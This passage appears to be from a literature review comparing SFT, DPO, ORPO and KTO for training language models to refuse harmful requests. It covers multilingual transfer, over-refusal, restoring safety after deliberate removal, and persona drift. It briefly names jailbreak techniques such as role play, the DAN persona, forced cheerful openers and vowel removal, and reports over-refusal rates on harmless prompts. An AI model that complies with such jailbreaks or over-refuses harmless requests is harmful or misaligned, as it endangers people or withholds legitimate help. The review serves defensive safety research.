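Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalises weakly because its loss includes an SFT term. An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), compared SFT with PPO. According to Janiak and colleagues' summary, SFT overfitted and handled out-of-distribution prompts less well, while PPO generalised better but could produce less varied answers. That study covered instruction-following and summarisation, and refusals may behave differently.

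The new experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term. Its SFT model was trained only on AlpacaFarm, so the false acceptance rate of 91.4% on DataAdvisor is for an instruction-following model with no safety training. It doesn't measure how well SFT on refusals would generalise. A fair test of the explanation would be to train the same checkpoint with SFT on the safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and compare the result with ORPO.

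KTO's results also count against the explanation. KTO has no SFT term, and it started from the same checkpoint and used the same learning rate as DPO. Yet its false acceptance rates on unfamiliar prompts were much closer to ORPO's than to DPO's, so weak generalisation evidently doesn't require an SFT term. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also describes preference-trained models in general as brittle on unfamiliar data. KTO did differ from DPO in one important setting, with a $\beta$ of 0.5 rather than 0.1, so it may have moved less from its reference model.

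ORPO's settings differed from DPO's in more ways:

- Its learning rate was $8 \times 10^{-6}$, eight times DPO's. This setting largely determines how far each step moves the weights. Large steps over five passes through the data could have made ORPO memorise its training examples. But ORPO was also worse than DPO on familiar prompts, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.
- It started from a model that had already gone through SFT, a stage that ORPO doesn't need. It is unclear whether the extra stage helped or hurt.
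- Its contrast weight was apparently 0.5 (the hyperparameter table lists it as $\beta$). That is five times what Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, so the SFT term had a smaller share of the loss than usual, which makes it a less obvious culprit.

The experiment is good evidence that this particular ORPO recipe generalised badly, but the cause is still unknown. Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result with a different recipe.

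### Giving SFT and DPO the same safety data

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, make the missing comparison while testing their own method. They took three chat models that already refused most harmful requests in English: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 100 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, they used the model's own refusal as the chosen answer and the dataset's unsafe answer as the rejected one. They translated these pairs into six other languages, making 700 in total, then used the same 700 pairs to train with every method and tuned each method separately.

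Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a wider range of settings in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. GPT-4o wrote one safe and one unsafe answer to each training prompt from the XSafety dataset. DPO and ORPO used both answers, while SFT used only the safe ones. The training prompts were in four languages and the test prompts in ten.

Both studies tested their models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Zhao and colleagues used six of the ten languages, and Qin and colleagues used all of them. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent. Both studies count irrelevant or meaningless answers as successful attacks, which inflates the rates for languages that a model can barely write.

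| Study and model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 22.3 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| Qin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |

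DPO's lead over SFT is not consistent across models. In Qin and colleagues' study, DPO is well ahead on Llama 3.1 and slightly ahead on Qwen2.5, but SFT is ahead on Qwen3. On the other three rows, the two methods are within a point of each other. The half-point difference on Gemma 2 is about ten answers out of 1,890.

Results from other tests are equally mixed. Zhao and colleagues used CSRT, a set of prompts that each mix several languages. On Llama 3.1, attack success fell from 18.1% to 13.7% with SFT, 5.7% with DPO and 3.9% with ORPO. On Qwen2.5, it started at 34.6%. SFT left it almost unchanged, DPO raised it to 37.5% and ORPO lowered it to 30.2%. Qin and colleagues used 500 translated prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which their models had not been trained on. Attack success on Llama 3 was 5.2% after SFT and 8.6% after DPO, while on Qwen3 the two methods were practically equal.

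The one large win for DPO may be partly due to the learning rates. Zhao and colleagues tried rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, a range that suits DPO but is low for SFT. Qin and colleagues allowed rates up to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for every method, and SFT caught up with DPO. The two studies used different models and data, so this explanation is plausible but not established. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) has the opposite imbalance. It trained the SFT models on the preferred answers from its DPO datasets, but its settings included a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT than for DPO, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

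On Llama 3.1, ORPO's attack success rate was about half of SFT's, which doesn't fit the prediction that ORPO should behave like SFT. But that prediction was for contrast weights of around 0.1, and Zhao and colleagues tried weights of up to 1.0. ORPO also had a lower attack success rate than DPO on four of the six rows, which doesn't fit its poor results against DPO in Janiak and colleagues' experiment.

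All these models had safety training before the comparison began, so the experiments measure how well each method extends existing refusals. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model had almost no refusals to extend. Even when they drew 16 answers from it at a temperature of 1.0 and let a reward model choose the best, the chosen answer was harmful for 73.9% of DataAdvisor's prompts. These experiments don't rule out a real advantage for DPO over SFT when a model must learn to refuse almost from scratch.

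### Languages left out of training

Translating a harmful request into a language missing from the safety data is a simple way to create an unfamiliar prompt. The harm stays the same, so a failure is easier to interpret than one on a new dataset.

Earlier research on toxic text showed that the effects of DPO can carry over in this way. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English data alone reduced toxicity in 17 languages. For the multilingual model mGPT, the probability of producing at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and the continuations became less varied.

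SFT can carry over too, but it did so less reliably in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025). It worked well in English, Spanish and German but very poorly in Chinese, which the paper links to the different script. The models also became more toxic on neutral prompts. The two studies used different models and data, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence about the training losses.

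Qin and colleagues provide a cleaner test. Their training data covered English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the test added Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Javanese and Swahili. The figures below are attack success rates in percent. On Llama 3, the results for Swahili differed so much from those for the other five new languages that Swahili is listed separately and the other five are averaged.

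| Llama 3 8B | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, five new languages | 20.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| MultiJail, Swahili | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 77.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, five new languages | 12.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Swahili | 65.2 | 33.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |

Outside Swahili, refusals carried over almost equally well with all three methods. Swahili accounts for ORPO's poor average on this model and for SFT's lead over DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One language is too little evidence to rank the methods in general, especially since SFT's large lead over DPO in Swahili appears on only one of the two prompt sets.

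Swahili also distorts the averages for the Qwen models, but equally for every method. Attack success in Swahili was around 95% or higher before and after training. Qin and colleagues' analysis of their own method on Qwen3 suggests that most of these failures are meaningless text, because the model can hardly write Swahili. In Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, SFT lowered Qwen3's average attack success on MultiJail to 4.8%, compared with 9.5% for DPO and 8.8% for ORPO. But in Javanese, SFT raised it from 19.7% to 35.9%, while DPO raised it to 23.2% and ORPO to 21.0%.

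A developer can use SFT and DPO together. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares models after SFT with the same models after a further stage of DPO. Across four comparisons, the average attack success rate on MultiJail's non-English prompts fell from between 1.2% and 2.6% after SFT to between 0.6% and 0.9% after DPO. The extra DPO stage clearly helped, although a second round of SFT might have helped too. The study also reports that its safety training carried over to 16 languages outside the 43 in its data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar combination for Singlish, where SFT and KTO together cut toxicity by 99%.

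### What the extra safety costs

DPO has a clearer advantage in preserving general knowledge, which Qin and colleagues tested with multiple-choice questions in many languages. Llama 3's accuracy was 48.2% before safety training and fell to 41.5% with DPO, 34.9% with ORPO and 17.7% with SFT. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the SFT model must often have failed to choose an option. If it was refusing harmless questions, then some of its apparent safety was just a general tendency to refuse.

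On school mathematics, the same model's score fell from 56.0% to 53.1% with DPO, 47.0% with ORPO and 20.8% with SFT. The order was the same on Qwen2.5, but the losses were smaller. On Qwen3, however, SFT raised the mathematics score from 64.9% to 73.4%, although it lowered the knowledge score.

The usual order makes sense if imitating the chosen answers causes the damage, since both SFT and ORPO do this. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on Gemma 2, whose training answers in other languages were machine-translated. Its Bengali mathematics score fell from 66.0% to 43.6% with SFT and 49.6% with ORPO, but rose slightly to 67.6% with DPO.

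The source of the refusals probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues trained each model on its own refusals, and SFT lowered Llama 3.1's average knowledge score by less than a point. Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers and higher learning rates, and saw much larger losses. Imitating another model's refusals can also reduce safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes an experiment in which training on unfiltered data with refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points, because the ambiguous refusals were hard for the smaller model to learn from. For a model that already refuses in English, the better-supported reason to prefer DPO to SFT is that DPO does less damage to the model's other abilities.

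## Why does ORPO come out weakest in one study and strongest in another?

The two studies compared ORPO with different methods. Janiak and colleagues ranked it below DPO, PPO and KTO. Nguyen and colleagues ranked it above two forms of SFT and did not test DPO. The only comparison the studies share is ORPO against SFT, and ORPO did better in both. Both sets of results would fit a single ranking with DPO first, ORPO second and SFT last.

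The studies don't establish that order, because neither tested SFT fairly. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model had no safety training, and Nguyen and colleagues' SFT models were trained on far fewer safety examples than their ORPO models.

### Three base models trained in three ways

Nguyen and colleagues' EMNLP 2026 paper is mainly about how refusal works inside a model, but it also measures behaviour. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, so the developers' own chat and safety tuning could not affect the results. They trained one copy of each model with ordinary SFT, another with ORPO, and a third with reasoning SFT, in which the training answers begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe.

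The paper lists a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, batches of 128 examples and three passes through the data for every method, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for ORPO. It lists these settings only for Llama and Gemma, but describes them as matched across all three models.

The tests used 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 prompts from StrongREJECT and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. The StrongREJECT set had 60 prompts for each of seven forms of request, one plain and six disguised. In the table, the WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the XSTest rows give the percentage of over-refusals. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and lower figures are better in every row.

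| Test and model | Base model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, Llama | 55.5 (53.3–57.6) | 47.8 (45.6–49.9) | 45.3 (43.0–47.4) | 21.8 (20.1–23.6) |
| WildJailbreak, Gemma | 59.1 (56.9–61.2) | 44.2 (41.8–46.0) | 38.6 (36.5–40.4) | 3.4 (2.6–4.2) |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen | 51.2 (49.1–53.4) | 35.3 (33.2–37.0) | 36.6 (34.5–38.7) | 18.8 (17.1–20.5) |
| StrongREJECT, Llama | 65.5 (61.0–69.8) | 34.3 (31.2–40.5) | 6.7 (4.5–9.0) | 1.2 (0.2–2.4) |
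| StrongREJECT, Gemma | 72.1 (67.9–76.4) | 31.0 (26.4–35.2) | 7.9 (5.5–10.5) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| StrongREJECT, Qwen | 33.3 (28.8–37.9) | 7.4 (5.0–10.0) | 4.3 (2.6–6.4) | 3.8 (2.1–5.7) |
| XSTest, Llama | 6.0 (3.2–8.8) | 59.6 (54.0–65.2) | 42.8 (36.8–48.8) | 34.4 (28.8–40.0) |
| XSTest, Gemma | 0.4 (0.0–1.2) | 36.0 (30.4–41.6) | 0.8 (0.0–2.0) | 31.6 (25.2–37.6) |
| XSTest, Qwen | 17.2 (12.8–22.0) | 62.4 (56.8–68.0) | 24.0 (18.4–29.6) | 32.0 (26.8–37.6) |

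On WildJailbreak, ORPO beat SFT by 16.5 to 40.8 points, and their intervals don't overlap on any model. The order is the same on StrongREJECT, but on Qwen the intervals for ORPO and SFT overlap slightly, and ORPO and reasoning SFT are practically tied.

The intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they show only how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. The paper reports one training run per model and method, and a second run could give different results. Even without retraining, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance when Nguyen and colleagues ran the Gemma ORPO model twice on 256 harmless prompts.

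ORPO's safety did not come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Its over-refusal rate was well below SFT's on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma it was only 4.4 points lower, a difference of 11 prompts, which is too small to draw a conclusion from. Reasoning SFT did far better on Gemma, with almost no over-refusal.

On Llama, role-play prompts succeeded against the SFT model 65% of the time, and prompts that told it to open with a cheerful agreement succeeded 56.7% of the time. ORPO blocked nearly all of both. On Qwen, about 11 of the 16 StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded against the ORPO model used prompts with their vowels removed. Nguyen and colleagues treat these results by attack type as preliminary because they tested each technique with 60 prompts.

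Most of ORPO's lead over SFT on StrongREJECT may not require rejected answers. Reasoning SFT used none, yet it closed 27.6 of the 33.1 points between SFT and ORPO on Llama, and 23.1 of the 31.0 on Gemma. On WildJailbreak, however, reasoning SFT was only slightly better than SFT on two models and no better on Qwen. The reasoning failed in one of the paper's examples, where a prompt told the Llama model to play an influencer who spreads coded hints that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The model's reasoning classed the request as creative writing and safe, and the model wrote the posts.

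ORPO may have reduced the models' general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%. Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT, and Gemma scored 45.0% after ORPO and about 53% after SFT. These gaps are unreliable, since two baseline runs of the Qwen ORPO model differed by a similar amount, scoring 49.5% and 57.0%.

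### A summary table that disagrees with the results

A summary table in the paper's appendix gives the wrong ranking. It lists reasoning SFT as having the strongest reduction in attack success, although ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on every model in both jailbreak tests. It also describes ORPO's over-refusal as "highest in Gemma", at 31.6%. That is neither the highest rate of the three methods on Gemma, where SFT reached 36.0%, nor ORPO's highest rate across the three models, since ORPO reached 34.4% on Llama.

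The detailed results are more trustworthy than the summary because they are consistent with the main text and with separate runs on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. In those runs, attacks on Gemma succeeded 43.2% of the time after SFT, 36% to 38% after reasoning SFT and 3.2% after ORPO.

### How much safety data did each model see?

Nguyen and colleagues did not train their SFT and ORPO models on quite the same data, although they describe their comparison as holding the data fixed and varying only the objective. Only a fifth of the SFT data was about safety, with 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, which Alpaca doesn't supply. They therefore matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data, which gave 11,179 training examples. They call these prompts, but they are presumably preference pairs,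 since BeaverTails has several answers to many of its questions. They mention no ordinary instructions in the ORPO set.

Over three passes, SFT processed 12,000 safety examples and ORPO processed about 33,500, or 2.8 times as many. ORPO took fewer training steps, roughly 262 compared with 469 for SFT, but all of them used safety examples. The chosen answers may also have differed, because the SFT data came ready-made from another team.

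At a $\lambda$ of 0.1, ORPO's loss is mostly the SFT term, so the two methods should have produced similar models from the same data. A gap of 16 to 41 points is therefore a reason to suspect the data. The missing control is SFT on the chosen answers from ORPO's 11,179 pairs. If that model also had a low attack success rate, the extra safety data would explain most of ORPO's lead.

Experiments with matched data give conflicting results on how much of ORPO's lead would remain. SFT and ORPO scored within three points of each other on every model Qin and colleagues tested. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ORPO kept a large lead on Llama 3.1, though low learning rates may have hurt SFT there. Both teams used models that already refused most harmful requests, which left less room for the methods to differ.

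However, ORPO refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than SFT did, even though a model trained only on safety data might be expected to refuse too much. This could be a real benefit of contrasting good and bad answers. It could also come from the data, if many of the chosen BeaverTails answers deal with a sensitive question helpfully instead of refusing it. A third possibility is measurement error, since the test counted stock refusal phrases and would miss refusals in unusual wording. It is hard to choose between these explanations without the missing control.

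### Restoring safety to a compromised model

A third study, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, Findings of ACL), compares ORPO with DPO directly. It examines how well a developer can restore safety to a model after someone has deliberately removed it. It also tests four forms of SFT that train small additions to a frozen model: LoRA, its relatives QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. On average, ORPO was the most effective of the six methods at removing safety.

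Zhang and colleagues found that DPO was the best method for restoring safety. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured the share of 1,900 harmful questions that got an unsafe answer. On Llama, DPO lowered this share the most for four of the six ways the model had been compromised. The other methods gave smaller, broadly similar improvements in most cases. On Gemma, DPO, ORPO, LoRA and QLoRA were all partly effective when the model had become unsafe. When it was still largely safe, further safety training with ORPO, LoRA or QLoRA made it less safe.

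Despite its advantage, DPO lowered Llama's average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense more than any other method Zhang and colleagues tried. Gemma's average stayed nearly level whatever the method. Zhang and colleagues describe DPO's drawback as slight in their introduction, but call the decline on Llama notable in their results section.

The drop in average score also depended on the training data. The main results used 950 examples from the safe-rlhf preference dataset. With 500 examples from the older hh-rlhf dataset, LoRA and QLoRA also caused large drops on Llama. In one case, LoRA lowered the average score from 77.5 to 55.8. IA3 caused almost no drop but restored little safety.

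ORPO's success varied widely with the data. In a separate series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ORPO to alternately remove and restore Llama's safety over five rounds. In the first round, restoring safety with the hh-rlhf dataset reduced the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The safe-rlhf dataset worked much better. Pairs that set a plain refusal against a harmful answer worked best, but they reused the questions from the removal stage, which made the task easier. Usefulness declined modestly over the five rounds.

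Zhang and colleagues explain DPO's lead much as Janiak and colleagues explain ORPO's weak generalisation. They say the SFT term makes ORPO copy the surface wording of safe answers, while DPO learns what separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. It used the same learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, for both DPO and ORPO. That is 30 times the rate Janiak and colleagues used for DPO, though training with LoRA normally calls for higher rates. At this rate, DPO may simply have changed the model more than ORPO did, which would explain both the greater safety and the greater loss of ability.

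The tests of usefulness also don't measure over-refusal. A Llama model that had started to refuse harmless requests would appear fully safe again on the harmful questions, and could lose accuracy on other tests by declining to answer. Qin and colleagues found that DPO harmed general knowledge the least of the three methods, so the large drop in usefulness here probably reflects this training setup more than DPO itself.

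### The three designs side by side

| | Janiak and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, restoring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions | Base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B | Chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, after attempts to remove their safety |
| ORPO's rivals | DPO, PPO, KTO | SFT, reasoning SFT | DPO, four forms of SFT |
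| Share of safety data | 53% for ORPO and its rivals; none for the SFT model | 20% for SFT; apparently 100% for ORPO | 100% |
| Training examples | 20,482 | 20,000 for SFT; 11,179 for ORPO | 950 or 500 |
| Learning rate | ORPO $8 \times 10^{-6}$; DPO $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ for all | DPO and ORPO $3 \times 10^{-5}$; SFT $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| ORPO's $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | Library default |
| Harmful test prompts | PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, DataAdvisor | WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT | XSTest, AdvBench, SafeBench, Do-Not-Answer |
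| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B, with a reference answer | LlamaGuard 3 8B | Majority vote of Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini |
| ORPO's place | Last of four | First of three | Behind DPO |

There is direct evidence that the starting model can reverse the ranking. With Qin and colleagues' data, ORPO came first on Qwen2.5 and last on Llama 3, although the Llama result was largely due to Swahili. Nguyen and colleagues' results also vary widely between models. Before training, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often against the Llama and Gemma base models. After ORPO training on the same data, the success rate was 21.8% on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma, a larger gap than between ORPO and SFT on Qwen.

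Differences in safety data could also reverse the order of ORPO and SFT, since the two finished close together when Qin and colleagues matched that data. Such differences can't explain why ORPO did worse than DPO in Janiak and colleagues' experiment, where both methods used the same data mixture.

The evidence on learning rates is only indirect. DPO beat ORPO both in Janiak and colleagues' experiment, where ORPO's rate was eight times DPO's, and in Zhang and colleagues', where the rates were equal. DPO can therefore win without a difference in rates. But the same rate can suit one method and be poor for another, and none of these studies reports ORPO at several rates.

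The difference in $\lambda$ alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 makes rejected answers less likely, while 0.1 barely does. If making harmful answers less likely makes a model safer, Janiak and colleagues' setting should have helped ORPO. $\lambda$ could explain the poor result only if a strong contrast harms generalisation, and no safety study covered here varied the weight to test this.

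The results may conflict because the studies used different kinds of test prompts. Janiak and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, asked mostly plain harmful questions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used mostly disguised ones. A method could train a model to recognise harmful subjects well but not to resist role play, or the reverse. None of the studies ran both DPO and ORPO on WildJailbreak, so this explanation is only a suspicion.

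A judge's strictness would affect every method in a study, so the judge could change the ranking only by favouring one method's style of answer. LlamaGuard might do this by rating muddled text as harmless. The ORPO models had apparently never seen ordinary instructions, so some of their answers could have been muddled, and the Llama ORPO model's near-chance score on MMLU fits that. But the Gemma ORPO model scored considerably above chance on MMLU and had the best safety result of all, so muddled output probably isn't the main reason for ORPO's success there.

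### Similar starting models can respond differently

Two starting models can look the same in every test and still respond differently to preference training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro showed this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) by varying only the last stretch of pre-training. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, taken after about 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one type of source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included some refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

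After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. DPO then made all of them refuse less, but by different amounts. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell for two of the copies, averaged over three training seeds.

| Harmful prompts | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
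| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The 8.2-point difference is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.9. Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text, so memorised questions don't explain the difference. A second classifier, which doesn't rely on stock refusal phrases, gave a similar result. The other four sources gave little or no protection. Safety text helped only when it came last. The effect also appeared with a second model family, Pythia, and with a reinforcement learning method in place of DPO.

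This makes the starting model a more serious confound in the conflicting ORPO results. Janiak and colleagues used a 2023 model, while Nguyen and colleagues used much newer ones, whose pre-training differed in far more than the last 500 million tokens. Checking that the models refuse at similar rates before fine-tuning would not remove the problem.

Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that starting preference training from an SFT model trained without safety data is non-standard. They add that ORPO's SFT term, which might have been expected to make up for the missing SFT on safety data, gave it no safety advantage. This is a reasonable argument against blaming the missing stage alone, but it doesn't show how LLaMA-7B's pre-training affected each method.

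Lu and colleagues' result is limited evidence here because they compared different starting models under the same method, and did not test ORPO or ask whether the starting model changes the ranking of methods. Their models were also small. When they repeated the intervention on a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the 500 million tokens they added were only about 0.01% of that amount, and the protection almost vanished. The effect on a large modern model would depend on the length and text of its final pre-training stage.

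## Which methods keep a model safe and its persona stable during further training on harmless tasks?

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used SFT to train two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions. They then gave the models 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

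Training on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst score from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Training on Dolly raised it slightly less. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples raised it far more, to 88.8% for GPT-3.5.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that learning to be helpful may directly weaken its tendency to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model less safe. Mixing 250 example refusals into the Alpaca data lowered the share of GPT-3.5's answers that were of the worst kind to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. That share was still about four times what it had been before training.

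Newer models have the same weakness. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, trained on harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with adversarial prompts four times as often as before. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Models were vulnerable whether they had learned to refuse through DPO or SFT.

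Qi et al. and Guo et al. both used SFT for the further training, so their results don't show whether another objective would do less damage.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training objectives in a paper from January 2026. Most of their results are for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but they also tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each training run used one of four kinds of task: school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset, engineering questions from SuperGPQA, legal reasoning, or cybersecurity. The mathematics and engineering questions have right answers. For the legal and cybersecurity tasks, a separate model scored each answer out of 100 against a reference.

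Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, that is roughly 125 to 4,000 problems. Every run used LoRA, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of two examples.

| Objective | How it trains the model | Its own setting |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates the task answers | None |
| Inoculation prompting | As SFT, but some prompts also ask for an unwanted behaviour | Each prompt has a 50% chance of this change |
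| Conditional fine-tuning | As SFT, but a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" comes before the prompt, in training and in use | None listed |
| DPO | Contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one | $\beta$ not listed |
| ORPO | Imitates the preferred answer and contrasts it with the rejected one | Contrast weight of 0.05 |
| KL-regularised | As SFT, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Penalty weight of 0.001 |

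Vennemeyer and colleagues measured safety using StrongREJECT prompts with five jailbreaks, including a request for a Wikipedia article and a character called DAN ("do anything now") who ignores all rules. They measured persona using the Dark Triad questionnaire.

### How the persona score works

The Dark Triad items come from a large set of trait questions that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. According to *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024), each trait has 500 statements that someone with the trait would agree with and 500 that they would reject, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one.

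The score, P(match), is the probability that the model gives the answer typical of the trait, averaged over the statements. For example, two invented statements for Machiavellianism are "Friends are mainly useful for what they can get me", where the typical answer is yes, and "I would feel bad about tricking a colleague", where it is no. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, P(match) is 0.15.

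Balancing the two kinds of statement keeps a general tendency to agree from changing the score. If training made the model 10 percentage points more likely to say yes to every statement, the two probabilities would become 0.2 and 0.1, and the average would still be 0.15. A model that ignored the statements would score 0.5.

The score is sensitive to small changes. If the probability of a Machiavellian answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4, P(match) rises a lot, but the model's most likely answer is still the harmless one.

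P(match) can also rise without the model becoming more manipulative. A safety-trained model presumably starts well below 0.5 on these traits, so if training on mathematics makes it less sure of its answers, its score moves up towards 0.5. Measuring some agreeable traits as well would help to distinguish the two explanations, since the scores on those would fall towards 0.5 if the model were only losing confidence.

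### Which personas drifted

On GSM8K, most changes at small and medium budgets were within the margin of error. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, the Dark Triad score rose most under SFT. Inoculation prompting followed SFT closely, and DPO drifted as well. With ORPO and KL-regularised training, the score did not differ significantly from the starting model's at any budget.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report similar patterns for Llama on the other three kinds of task, and for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B on GSM8K. The patterns are therefore less likely to be a fluke of one model. They conclude that the objective and the amount of training matter more than the subject, though they also found less drift after training on legal reasoning.

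Although the Dark Triad scores changed, results on general tests of toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias and emotional understanding stayed mostly level. This is some evidence that the models weren't simply becoming muddled. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), an earlier paper that shares an author with this one, also found little change on similar tests after harmless training in specialised subjects.

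The most important comparison is between ORPO and SFT, but the reported tests compare each method only with the starting model. Suppose SFT raised the score by 0.05 and ORPO by 0.03, each with a margin of error of 0.04. Only SFT's drift would be statistically significant, but the 0.02 difference between the methods would be well within the combined margin of about 0.06. Testing ORPO directly against SFT on the same statements would settle whether they differ.

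The KL result is hard to explain because the penalty was so weak. In the earlier worked example, halving the probabilities of both answers raised the KL divergence to 1.64 and the SFT loss by 0.69. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for that change would be only 0.0016, so training with this penalty should be almost the same as plain SFT. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which also uses a KL penalty to preserve safety during fine-tuning, sets the weight at 3. That is 3,000 times larger, although the weights are not directly comparable because its penalty applies only to tokens that matter for safety.

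One possible explanation is that the code sums the penalty over all the tokens in an answer while averaging the task loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than its weight suggests. The other is chance, since two nearly identical training runs can end up with visibly different Dark Triad scores. Chance could also explain ORPO's stability, particularly as its loss is close to SFT's too.

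### Which models resisted jailbreaks

ORPO's advantage is less clear in the safety results. The table gives Llama's attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five jailbreaks and all training budgets, with 95% margins of error.

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
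| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
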